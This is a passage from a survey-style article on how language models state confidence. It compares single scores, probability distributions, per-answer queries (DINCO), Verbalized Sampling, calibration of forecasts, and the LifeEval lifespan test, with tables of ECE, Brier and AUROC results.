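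A general lowering of the numbers probably also explains part of the gain. It fits the losses on MedQA and the small change in Qwen3-4B's AUROC. It can't explain all of GPT-4.1's improvement, because an equal lowering would leave the AUROC unchanged. The normalized ratings provide further evidence, since they are computed from the same ratings and only the arithmetic differs. On closed questions, normalization raised GPT-4.1's AUROC from 0.680 to 0.750, so the ratings of the rival answers contained useful information about whether the leading answer was right. On open questions, it lowered the AUROC from 0.733 to 0.674. A stricter test would apply temperature scaling to the single confidences and measure how much of the distribution's advantage remained, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

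The program's normalization has a lower average ECE than the model's own distribution in three of the four rows. On closed questions, this advantage comes from one hard set, MedXpertQA, where GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.115 with the program's normalization and 0.290 with its own distribution. On MMLU-Pro, the program's normalization was worse, with an ECE of 0.129 compared with 0.045. When a model lacks the relevant knowledge, it tends to give many options similar ratings. Dividing each rating by their large total produces low confidences, which suit a set where most of the model's answers are wrong.

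Wang, Ma and Liu also tested open questions without the "None of the above" option. Qwen3-4B's ECE rose from 0.331 to 0.501, and GPT-4.1's from 0.100 to 0.126. This happened because the probabilities still had to sum to 1. That requirement usually reduces overconfidence, but it increases overconfidence when the model can't assign probability to every listed answer being wrong. Suppose a model would give one answer 0.4, another 0.2, and "None of the above" 0.4. Without that option, the first two rise to 0.67 and 0.33.

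### Asking about each answer separately

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, object to showing a model all the candidate answers at once, because it can then use simple arithmetic to make its numbers sum to 1. This hides that the model would have accepted several incompatible answers if asked about each one alone. They ask about each candidate separately and use the total confidence as a sign of how little information the model has about the question.

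They hypothesize that models are suggestible. When a model has little information about a subject, simply including a claim in the prompt may raise its confidence in that claim. For example, a model with little information about Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin represent this as a multiplier:

f(c) = β × g(c)

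where f(c) is the confidence that the model reports in claim c, g(c) is the confidence it would have without the bias, and β is the strength of the bias. They assume that β is about the same for rival claims on one subject. If exactly one of those claims is true and the unbiased confidences are coherent, the values of g must sum to 1. The reported confidences therefore sum to β, and dividing by their total removes the bias. For the two birth years alone, β would be 1.2 and each year would get 0.5. Adding other plausible years would lower both.

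To test the hypothesis, they had Qwen3-8B rate ten possible answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. If the ratings reflected the model's lack of knowledge, their total should have been lower on the questions it got wrong, but both the mean and the median total were higher. This fits the hypothesis but does not isolate the effect of mentioning a claim, because a model that can't tell ten plausible answers apart might rate them all highly for another reason. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about four options one at a time and found totals well above 100%, which could also have either explanation.

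The full method, called DINCO, works as follows.

1. The model answers the question and produces several wrong but plausible alternatives, called distractors. If token probabilities are available, the program finds them with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations as the text grows. Otherwise, it asks the model for a list.
2. The program asks about each answer in a separate prompt and records the confidence.
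3. A second model, trained to judge whether one statement implies or contradicts another, gives each distractor a weight w between 0 and 1. The weight is low if the distractor repeats another one or does not contradict the main answer.
4. The program divides the confidence in the main answer, f(c₀), by the weighted total, or by 1 if the total is smaller:

   normalized confidence = f(c₀) / max(1, f(c₀) + Σ w_i × f(c_i))

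5. It averages the result with a measure of self-consistency, the share of repeated replies that agree with the main answer.

The weights prevent double counting. If the answer rated 0.6 in the earlier example appeared twice in different words, the total would be 2.4 instead of 1.8, and the leading answer's normalized confidence would fall from 0.50 to 0.375. Giving each version a weight of one half restores the correct total. In a test on TriviaQA, removing the weights raised the ECE of the normalized confidence from 0.171 to 0.358, which was worse than not normalizing. Double counting might also explain why normalization lowered the AUROC on open questions in the study by Wang, Ma and Liu, since a model can easily list one answer to such a question in two forms.

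The divisor has a minimum of 1 because the list may not include the right answer. If the separate confidences were 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the leading answer would stay at 0.4, whereas dividing by their total of 0.6 would raise it to 0.67.

The table compares the ECE of several methods on two sets of factual questions. The single confidence here is P(True), with "Yes" and "No" as the two permitted replies.

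| Method | Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA | GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Single confidence | 0.240 | 0.547 |
| Top-k with ten guesses | 0.341 | 0.338 |
| Self-consistency | 0.236 | 0.220 |
| Normalized confidence | 0.171 | 0.164 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.089 |

Averaged over the models, DINCO's ECE was lower than the best competing method's by 0.077 on TriviaQA, 0.092 on SimpleQA and 0.055 on individual claims in model-written biographies. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-8B, DINCO with ten calls was better calibrated than self-consistency even with 100.

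The method is less useful when a program can read only the model's text. In that setting, GPT-4.1's ECE on SimpleQA was 0.161, better than the 0.220 for self-consistency, which means asking the question repeatedly and counting how often the replies agree. But its AUROC was only 0.605, compared with 0.750 for self-consistency, so self-consistency would be better for finding the least reliable answers.

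These results don't settle whether asking separate questions is better than asking for a distribution. Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared DINCO with top-k guesses, whose probabilities don't have to add up to a set total. DINCO also needs about ten calls, while a distribution needs one.

### When the alternatives are hard to list

Wang, Ma and Liu found a clear failure on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. They gave its text-only mathematics problems to Qwen3-4B.

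| Request | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence | 0.239 | 0.240 | 0.741 |
| Top-k | 0.281 | 0.271 | 0.774 |
| Distribution | 0.305 | 0.298 | 0.653 |

Wang, Ma and Liu explain that a question such as "What was Michael Jackson's first album?" brings several plausible titles to mind, whereas the steps of a mathematical solution usually lead to only one result. Any probability the model does not assign to that result belongs to a huge number of other results, each of them unlikely. It should therefore go to "None of the above", which here means "I may have made a mistake somewhere".

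The figures suggest that Qwen3-4B put little probability there. Between the first and last rows, the ECE rose by 0.066 while accuracy fell by 0.064. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.97 with both prompts. Writing a distribution evidently did not make it less sure of its leading answer, even though that answer was wrong more often.

Reinforcement learning on other mathematics questions largely fixed the problem. Afterwards, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.229 with a single confidence score, 0.201 with top-k and 0.205 with a distribution.

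A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, did better without special training. *Probability is Not Enough* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested it with the same three kinds of prompt on four sets of contest problems. The average ECE was 0.402 with a single confidence score, 0.321 with top-k and 0.324 with a distribution, so rating alternatives helped, but requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 added nothing. The paper calculated these errors on samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model that always reported certainty would have an ECE of 0.50 however many problems it solved. A fall in accuracy therefore could not raise the error the way it did on OlympiadBench.

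Even on ordinary factual questions, models do not always use "None of the above" consistently. On HotpotQA, both GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-4B tended to list more answers and give this option more probability as their confidence in the leading answer fell. But the probability of "None of the above" dropped sharply when that confidence was between 0.3 and 0.4, where a model should still have plenty of doubt. Reinforcement learning made Qwen3-4B's pattern much smoother.

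## Does asking for a distribution change the answer or only the number beside it?

Average accuracy barely changed when Wang, Ma and Liu asked models for a distribution instead of a single confidence score. The models may have kept nearly all their answers, or changed many and gained about as many right ones as they lost.

Suppose a model answers "Dry, 0.8" to a question about tomorrow's weather. If asked for a distribution instead, it might give dry 0.6, rain 0.3 and snow 0.1, which changes the probability but leaves dry as the most likely answer. Or it might give rain 0.5, dry 0.4 and snow 0.1, which makes rain the most likely answer. The answer can also change while the model's probabilities stay the same, because there are several ways to turn a distribution into a single answer.

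### One distribution, three answers

Suppose a model rates an essay on levels from 0 to 3 and gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.30. The most likely level is 0. The mean level is

0 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.30 = 1.45

which rounds to 1. The median is the first level at which the running total of the probabilities reaches one half. The totals are 0.40, 0.45, 0.70 and 1, so the median is 2.

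| Rule | Answer | Chance of being exactly right | Chance of being within one level | Average distance from the true level | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely level | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 3.75 |
| Rounded mean | 1 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.25 | 1.85 |
| Median | 2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 1.95 |

If the probabilities are sound, the most likely level is exactly right most often, the median has the smallest average distance from the truth, and the rounded mean has the smallest average squared distance.

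The number beside the answer has to match the rule used to choose that answer. Here the rounded mean is level 1, to which the model gives the lowest probability. A program that reports level 1 and prints the largest probability, 0.40, next to it overstates the confidence in that answer by a factor of eight.

### Choice and Score

Rao and Callison-Burch tested two of these rules when they had Jev and the Decider grade texts. For Choice questions, they took the most likely option, and for Score questions, they rounded the expected level. The table shows how often each result exactly matched the human label.

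| Rated texts | Jev, Choice | Jev, Score | Decider, Choice | Decider, Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays (ELLIPSE) | 13.4% | 15.3% | 47.1% | 51.0% |
| Single dialogue turns (FED-Turn) | 56.2% | 66.7% | 50.1% | 48.0% |
| Whole dialogues (FED-Dialogue) | 48.6% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 37.8% |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 48.6% | 44.4% | 63.1% | 55.3% |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 68.7% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 71.7% |
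| Fact-based chats (USR-TC) | 62.0% | 66.2% | 60.6% | 69.4% |
| Persona chats (USR-PC) | 56.4% | 55.0% | 57.8% | 48.9% |

Jev did significantly better with Score on the essays, both sets of FED dialogues and the fact-based chats. Its other three differences were not significant. The Decider did significantly better with Score on the essays and the fact-based chats, but significantly worse on the assistant replies and the persona chats.

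The rounding rule explains little of Jev's 10.5-point gain on FED-Turn. Rao and Callison-Burch applied both rules to each set of probabilities. With Jev's Choice probabilities, accuracy was 56.2% using the most likely level and 55.4% using the rounded mean. With its Score probabilities, accuracy was 64.6% and 66.7%. At least four-fifths of the gain therefore came from the different probabilities, so changing the question type changed which level Jev favored.

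According to TypeSafe's documentation, Score evaluates each level separately, without showing the model the level's number or its neighbors. That may be why the probabilities differ, although the swap can't confirm it. FED-Turn's scale has three levels, "No", "Somewhat" and "Yes". Jev picked "Somewhat" for 11.2% of the ratings with Choice and 29.1% with Score, while 32.6% of the human labels were "Somewhat". With Choice, it never picked "Somewhat" in the 75 ratings for correctness or the 75 for fluency.

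Ratings from Score were also within one level of the label more often than ratings from Choice, for both models and on all seven sets. On FED-Turn, switching from Choice to Score lowered the Decider's exact accuracy by 2.1 points but raised the share of its ratings within one level from 85.9% to 93.7%. Rounding a mean tends to have this effect because it favors the middle of the scale. The better question type therefore depends partly on whether near misses receive any credit.

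### An option that disappeared

The comparison also changed the available options, because Choice offered "Cannot assess / not applicable" and Score did not. Jev used it for only 28 of 3,414 ratings, but 17 of those were on a single criterion for whole dialogues, whether the system "is able to recover from errors that it makes".

Abstaining was often reasonable there. The human raters could also answer "N/A", and did so in 29 of 125 ratings, mostly noting that the system had made no error. Jev abstained on all seven dialogues where at least two raters answered "N/A". However, the human label averages only the numerical ratings, so a dialogue can have a label even if most raters thought the question did not apply.

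Rao and Callison-Burch leave abstentions out of the accuracy figures, so Choice's 48.6% covers 208 ratings and Score's 51.6% covers 225. On the 208 ratings with an answer to both question types, Choice matched the label on 101 and Score on 116, so Score led by 7.2 points, compared with 3.0 points in the overall figures. Score's total over all 225 ratings was also 116, so it matched the label on none of the 17 where Choice abstained.

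### Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

Average accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change. If a model gets 70% of 200 questions right with each of two prompts, it may have given the same 140 right answers both times. It may also have lost up to 60 of those and gained the same number of others, and at that maximum 120 of its 200 answers changed. Only a question-by-question comparison can distinguish these cases, and Rao and Callison-Burch published one for Jev.

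| Rated texts | Ratings compared | Only Choice right | Only Score right | Net gain from Score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays | 1,548 | 18 | 47 | 1.9 |
| Single dialogue turns | 525 | 14 | 69 | 10.5 |
| Whole dialogues | 208 | 5 | 20 | 7.2 |
| Assistant replies | 352 | 36 | 24 | −3.4 |
| Long answers | 358 | 13 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Fact-based chats | 216 | 6 | 15 | 4.2 |
| Persona chats | 179 | 10 | 8 | −1.1 |

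On the long answers, accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, although 29 ratings (8%) switched between right and wrong. On the assistant replies, 60 ratings (17%) switched, leaving 12 fewer correct ratings.

Even these counts leave out changes from one wrong level to another. On the essays, Choice and Score disagreed on 215 ratings, always by one level, and both were wrong on 150 of them. Score gave the higher level in 179 of the 215, which was bound to help because Jev graded these essays too low.

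Some of the changes are probably noise. Jev can answer the same question differently on different days, and about 3% of its verdicts on one set of yes/no criteria flipped at least once in five passes. It graded the seven sets in the table only once with each question type, so the share of changes due to chance is unknown.

For text-writing models, the evidence consists mostly of averages. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of whether asking for a confidence disturbs the answer. The researchers repeated their eight-task main experiment without the request, and accuracy did not change. In models with instruction training, none of the internal measures changed significantly either, but in base models, which lack that training, the request shifted the internal probabilities modestly. Asking for a single confidence therefore seems fairly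 harmless, though unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that every answer stayed the same.

### Five estimates of one probability

A model can also give a distribution over possible values of a probability. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, An-Sheng Jhang asked models how likely a statement about an everyday scene was to be true, before and after giving them a sentence of new information. One version of the question asked for a single probability, and the other asked for five estimates of that probability, each with a weight for how likely the model considered it. The weights had to sum to 1.

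The five estimates are all probabilities for the same statement, so they don't need to add up to 100%. For one scene, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave estimates of 15%, 20%, 12%, 25% and 8%, which add up to 80%, with weights of 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10. Multiplying each estimate by its weight and adding the results gives 16.95%, the event probability that Jhang compared with the direct answer.

The scenes came from a dataset in which people had written one sentence to make each statement more likely and another to make it less likely. Every probability came from a separate conversation. With p₀ for the probability before the new information, p₊ for the one after the supporting sentence and p₋ for the one after the opposing sentence, the average movement in the intended direction is

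movement = ½ × [(p₊ − p₀) + (p₀ − p₋)] = (p₊ − p₋) / 2

If a model gives a probability of 80% after the supporting sentence and 40% after the opposing one, its movement is 20 points, half the difference between the two, whatever probability it gave beforehand.

Jhang ran the main test on 15 configurations, each a model and a way of running it. With the direct request, every configuration's estimates moved in the intended direction, by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 points. Asking for five estimates made extreme probabilities (5% or less, or 95% or more) rarer in every configuration, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. It also changed the size of the movement, from 13.7 points smaller to 0.5 points larger. The table shows seven of the configurations, all with the new information presented as fact. Its last three columns show how the movement changed under three ways of reading the same five estimates.

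| Model | Extreme answers, direct | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, direct | Change, weighted mean | Change, plain mean | Change, estimate with the highest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | −13.7 | −13.3 | −14.5 |
| Qwen3-8B (run locally) | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | −7.9 | −10.3 | −4.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4% | 4.2% | 17.6 | −2.3 | −5.9 | +1.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | −2.5 | −3.1 | −2.1 |
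| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 38.8% | 22.5% | 26.6 | −2.5 | −4.2 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 | −3.7 | −4.7 | −2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.9 |

OLMo-2 lost about two-thirds of its movement and the local Qwen3-8B more than two-fifths, while the commercial models lost little or nothing. These groups differ in size, but also in maker, training and the software that ran them.

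The dataset can't show whether a smaller movement is better or worse, because it records which way each sentence should push the probability but not how far. If a direct answer jumps from 50% to 95%, dampening the jump improves the forecast when the evidence justifies only 80%, but makes the model respond too little when the evidence justifies 95%. Jhang suggests also testing information that should have no effect, such as an irrelevant number, to see whether asking for five estimates reduces every response or only the unjustified ones.

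In 14 of the 15 configurations, the estimate with the highest weight moved most, the weighted mean came next and the plain mean moved least. The exception was OLMo-2, whose weights added up to roughly 1 in fewer than a third of its replies. Jhang devised this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs a fresh test.

In one case, the rule for reducing the model's estimates to a single number determined whether it appeared to accept or reject the evidence. The scene showed an older woman at a computer. The new information, that she was standing at a counter in an Apple store, should have made the statement less likely. Gemma 4 26B's most heavily weighted estimate fell from 75% to 15%, and the weighted mean fell from 49.6% to 32.5%. The plain mean rose from 20% to 37% because it counted unlikely possibilities, such as the woman having brought in her own laptop for repair, as heavily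 as likely ones.

### Why the movement shrank

In a smaller test with 30 scenes and two older OpenAI models, Jhang changed one part of the request at a time. The movement here is averaged over two versions of each prompt, one that stated the new information as fact and one that began "Someone said that". The spread is the standard deviation, in points, of the five estimates within a reply.

| Request | GPT-4o mini, movement | GPT-4o mini, spread | GPT-4.1 mini, movement | GPT-4.1 mini, spread |
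|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probability | 21.6 | – | 20.5 | – |
| A few sentences of reasoning, then one probability | 19.7 | – | 21.2 | – |
| Five estimates, weights must sum to 1 | 13.2 | 15.2 | 12.0 | 22.3 |
| Five estimates, weights need not sum to 1 | 12.2 | 15.4 | 13.2 | 19.1 |
| Five estimates, no weights | 18.7 | 6.6 | 18.3 | 7.9 |

Requiring the weights to sum to 1 made little difference. Dropping the weights altogether brought back most of the movement, but the five estimates were then much closer together. Leaving the weights out of the request changes what the model writes, while ignoring them afterwards changes only how a program reads it and usually makes the movement smaller.

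A steady average can also hide changes in direction, as it did with the local Qwen3-8B. With the direct request, the model's probability moved the intended way after 65.8% of the sentences, stayed the same after about 20% and moved the wrong way after about 15%. With five estimates, it again moved the intended way after 65.8%, but stayed the same after only 5% and moved the wrong way after 29%. A direct answer is often a round number, and two answers of 85% register as no change. A weighted mean can take almost any value, so small differences that rounding would hide count as movement in one direction or the other. Much of that movement may be noise, since asking Qwen3-8B the same question twice changed its answer by an average of 9.6 points with the direct request and 7.7 with five estimates.

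### When the probability describes how often a response occurs

Some requests for a distribution are meant to change the answer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed one as a remedy for "mode collapse", the tendency of chat models to keep giving the same typical reply. A user who wants a joke about coffee adds an instruction such as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities."

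They trace the problem to the human ratings used in chat training, because raters tend to prefer familiar text. In their model of that training, replies of equal quality end up with probabilities

p_after ∝ p_before^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

where α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text and β is the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier self. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which increases the lead of whatever was already most common. For example, if two equally good jokes start at 0.6 and 0.4 and γ is 5, they end at about 0.88 and 0.12. In 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct, the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model measured how typical the text was.

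*Verbalized Sampling* measures the variety of replies by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and scoring how different the lists are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | One reply at a time | List of five, no probabilities | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for probabilities raised variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its original level. But asking for a plain list of five responses accounts for about 60% of that gain on stories, 65% on poems and nearly 90% on jokes, so the probabilities themselves contribute the smaller part. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) later found that asking for probabilities had no advantage over a plain request for every answer. With the researchers' existing request for all answers, the first 100 answers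 to simple questions covered 92.4% of the possibilities for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.8% for GPT-4o. With the original Verbalized Sampling prompt, they covered 89.3% and 77.6%.

Asking for a distribution can change the answers drastically. Asked 100 times to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet said "California" 95 times and named only two states in all. With Verbalized Sampling, which asks for several answers and their probabilities, California came up five times and the model named 20 states. Accuracy didn't change, because all of those answers are correct.

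On factual questions with one right answer, accuracy stayed about the same on average. On 300 SimpleQA questions, the models' top answer was right 31.0% of the time with the direct request and 32.9% with Verbalized Sampling. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 18.3% to 25.0%, while Qwen3-235B fell from 41.6% to 38.1%. GPT-4.1 answered 132 questions correctly (44.0%) with each request, though not necessarily the same 132.

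The probabilities in these replies describe how often each response would occur. In the paper's example, the model gives California a probability of 0.25 and Alaska 0.17. Both are certainly US states, so the answer confidence for each should be 1. An evaluator who read 0.25 as answer confidence would give California a squared error of (0.25 − 1)² ≈ 0.56 and conclude that the model was badly underconfident about geography. A joke has no right answer, so its probability can't be answer confidence.

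*Verbalized Sampling* compares the state probabilities with how often each state appears as an answer in a collection of about 900 million web documents. It measures the difference by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For GPT-4.1, the divergence was 0.542 when the researchers asked for one state at a time, 0.438 for a plain list and 0.139 for the probabilities the model wrote. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 0.759, 0.438 and 0.150. The web collection is only a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data, and the test covers a single question.

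When a model simulates rolls of a fair die, how often it answers "4" should match the probability of rolling a 4, which is one in six. Over 600 simulated rolls per method, the average divergence from a fair die was 0.926 when the models rolled once per request, 0.058 when they listed five rolls, and 0.027 when they also gave probabilities.

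## What does confidence mean when the answer is itself a forecast or a quantity?

If a model gives rain a probability of 0.5, the next day's weather can't prove that answer right or wrong, so asking how confident the model is in its 0.5 has to mean asking how well-founded the estimate is. Similarly, a guess that someone will live to exactly 78 is probably wrong by some amount, so a confidence number means little unless the question specifies how close counts as right.

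### Two coins, both at 0.5

Suppose a forecaster has tossed one coin many times and got as many heads as tails, but knows nothing about a second coin, which could be heavily biased. For the forecaster, the chance of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both coins. But the forecaster knows much more about the first coin's long-run share of heads, p, than about the second coin's.

Beta distributions, the curves from the earlier rain example, can describe that knowledge. The height of Beta(α, β) at each value of p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and

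mean = α / (α + β)

variance = αβ / ((α + β)² × (α + β + 1))

Beta(1, 1) describes the unknown coin. It is flat, so every value of p is equally plausible. Each head adds 1 to α and each tail adds 1 to β. After 49 heads and 49 tails, the distribution is Beta(50, 50), which has a narrow peak around 0.5 and describes the well-tested coin.

| | Well-tested coin, Beta(50, 50) | Unknown coin, Beta(1, 1) |
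|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads on the next toss | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Standard deviation of p | 0.050 | 0.289 |
| Chance of heads after one more head | 51/101 ≈ 0.505 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |
| Chance that the next two tosses are both heads | 0.252 | 0.333 |

Someone betting on a single toss can ignore the difference between the coins, but it matters if they will see more tosses before betting or are betting on several at once.

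One outcome per question can't show whether a forecaster's confidence in an estimate is justified. The chance of heads on a single toss is the mean of the curve, however wide the curve is, so the Brier score is the same for both forecasts of 0.5. Dai and colleagues showed this by training a small network on 30,000 simulated questions with one outcome each. Where the true curve was Beta(50, 10), the network learned Beta(1.4, 0.4). Its mean of 0.78 was fairly close to the true 0.83, but the curve was much too wide, as if almost no evidence supported the estimate.

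### Asking for a probability and for confidence in it

In their main study, Dai and colleagues used two prompts for real forecasting questions. In one, they asked only for the probability that the question would resolve as true. In the other, they also asked "how confident you are in that probability", from 0 for no confidence to 1 for extremely confident. This wording separates the event probability from confidence in the estimate, but the confidence scale has no unit. A confidence of 0.8 in a forecast of 0.5 doesn't imply that anything will happen 80% of the time, and the prompt doesn't specify how far new evidence should move such a forecast.

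The test used 1,614 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, all resolved after the seven models' training data ended. Stated confidence was a noisy guide to error, and forecasts with lower confidence did not reliably have worse Brier scores. The variation between a model's answers when it was asked the same question several times was more informative. Forecasts that varied more tended to have larger errors, although this relationship weakened among the most variable ones. Dai and colleagues used the human forecasts to train a separate model, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, but did not compare stated confidence with disagreement among human forecasters.

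The calibrator is a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that reads the question and another model's forecast, and returns a weighted mixture of five beta distributions. The mean is the corrected forecast and the variance is its uncertainty. Training rewards the calibrator for giving high probability to what happened and for matching the spread of human forecasts. The table compares it with Platt scaling, which fits a curve with two adjustable numbers to past forecasts and outcomes. (AUROC here ranks events, not answers.)

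| Forecast | Claude Sonnet 4: Brier | AUROC | ECE | Qwen3-8B: Brier | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated probability | 0.146 | 0.723 | 0.104 | 0.185 | 0.633 | 0.164 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.723 | 0.034 | 0.151 | 0.633 | 0.094 |
| Calibrator, trained on outcomes only | 0.128 | 0.732 | 0.036 | 0.138 | 0.662 | 0.044 |
| Calibrator, trained on outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.742 | 0.027 | 0.137 | 0.673 | 0.050 |

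For Claude, Platt scaling alone achieved most of the improvement in the Brier score, and the human forecasts improved it by another 0.003. Since 83% of the events did not happen, giving every event a probability of 0.17 would score 0.141, better than Claude's own forecasts and only slightly worse than the calibrated forecasts from Qwen3-8B. The average human forecast scored 0.061. The calibrator clearly outperformed Platt scaling on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a market absent from its training. It lowered the ECE of Qwen3-32B from 0.097 to 0.059, while Platt scaling raised it to 0.148.

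The calibrator's variance also followed forecasting error more consistently than stated confidence did. That doesn't prove the variance measures how well supported a forecast is. The well-tested coin has a Brier score of 0.25 on every toss, even though its probability is firmly established, while a poorly supported forecast of 0.05 would average about 0.05 if the true probability happened to match it. Variance and expected error are also mathematically linked, since for a fixed α + β both are largest when the mean is 0.5. A stricter test would compare forecasts with similar probabilities but different variances, which the paper doesn't do.

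Human disagreement is an imperfect substitute too. If 100 people forecast the first toss of the unknown coin, nearly all of them will say 0.5, and a calibrator trained on their agreement would learn to treat that estimate as solid. The Polymarket data may be closer to the intended meaning, because they record how much the market price moved over time. But Dai and colleagues never gave the calibrator new evidence to test whether its high-variance forecasts should move most.

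### Trust in new information

How far an estimate should move also depends on how much the forecaster trusts the new information. Richardson (2025), in *Learning with Confidence*, develops a mathematical theory of this trust, which the paper also calls "confidence". With no trust, an observation leaves beliefs unchanged, and with full trust, the learner accepts it completely. One simple rule for the cases between mixes the old and new beliefs:

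updated belief = (1 − t) × old belief + t × belief after fully accepting the observation

where t is the trust, from 0 to 1. Suppose a friend reports that the unknown coin came up heads, but the friend has poor eyesight and t is 0.5. The chance of heads on the next toss rises to 0.5 × 0.500 + 0.5 × 0.667 ≈ 0.583, instead of 0.667. The same report about the well-tested coin moves its estimate only to about 0.502. Independent reports of the same toss add up with diminishing effect. Two reports with t = 0.5 have a combined trust of 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, which takes the unknown coin to 0.625.

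Trust in a report differs from the probability that its content is true. If an unreliable website announces that the sun rose this morning, a reader should place little trust in the announcement but still give the event a probability near 1. Trust can also differ from accuracy. Richardson gives the example of a program that screens job applications. An employer trying to end discrimination should not let the program learn much from records of past hiring, even if they are perfectly accurate.

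Richardson separates three meanings of "confidence" with the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining an estimate with a noisy measurement. The filter moves the estimate by a fraction K of the gap between the two, and the best value is

K = σ² / (σ² + r²)

where σ² is the variance of the current estimate and r² is the variance of the sensor's errors. If the estimated temperature is 20°C with σ² = 4, and a thermometer with r² = 12 reads 26°C, then K is 0.25 and the new estimate is 21.5°C. K is the trust in this reading, r² describes the sensor's reliability, and σ² describes the uncertainty in the belief itself. A language model that has just read a news story and is asked "How confident are you?" could reasonably answer about the story, the event or its own forecast.

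### A range around a guessed age

For quantities, a question can set a range and ask for the chance that the true value falls inside it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LifeEval, a test that does this with human lifespans. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, then states its best guess of the age at death and its certainty that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

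American life tables supply the actual probability for each guess. For a guess k and a range of r years either side, it is

Σ S_i × q_i, for every age i from k − r to k + r

where S_i is the chance of surviving from the given age to age i, and q_i is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Each confidence therefore has a known probability to match. Michael and colleagues put 808 such questions to 11 models, five of them sold as reasoning models (marked R).

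| Model | Average actual chance | Average stated confidence | ECE | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (R) | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| GPT-o3 (R) | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (R) | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (R) | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (R) | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
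| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The best possible guesses would average 56.8%, so nearly all the models guessed well and differed mainly in their confidence. As questions get harder, the last column is about 0 if confidence falls as fast as the actual chance of being right, and about 1 if confidence stays the same. Claude Haiku 3 was close to 1.

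Across all models, average confidence for the one-year range was 34.2% and the actual chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, confidence was 80.5% and the actual chance was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern the "hard-easy effect" when they find it in people. It can arise because confidence responds too little to difficulty. Someone who says 60% for every range, for example, will be overconfident about narrow ranges and underconfident about wide ones.

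The prompt's wording could have affected the models' confidence scores, because it describes confidence in one place as the probability that "your answer is correct" and in another as the probability that the true age falls in the range. A model that gave the probability of naming the exact year would report numbers that were too low, which might contribute to the underconfidence at 20 years. This misreading can't explain the overconfidence at one year, because naming the exact year is even less likely than guessing within a year of it.

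Some models may also have memorized the life tables. A language model judge found strong evidence of this in about 71% of the responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It found almost no such evidence for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which still had an ECE of 0.037 on the 692 responses with no sign of memorization. The hard-easy effect also remained when Michael and colleagues excluded the suspect responses.

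### Stated intervals and full distributions in people

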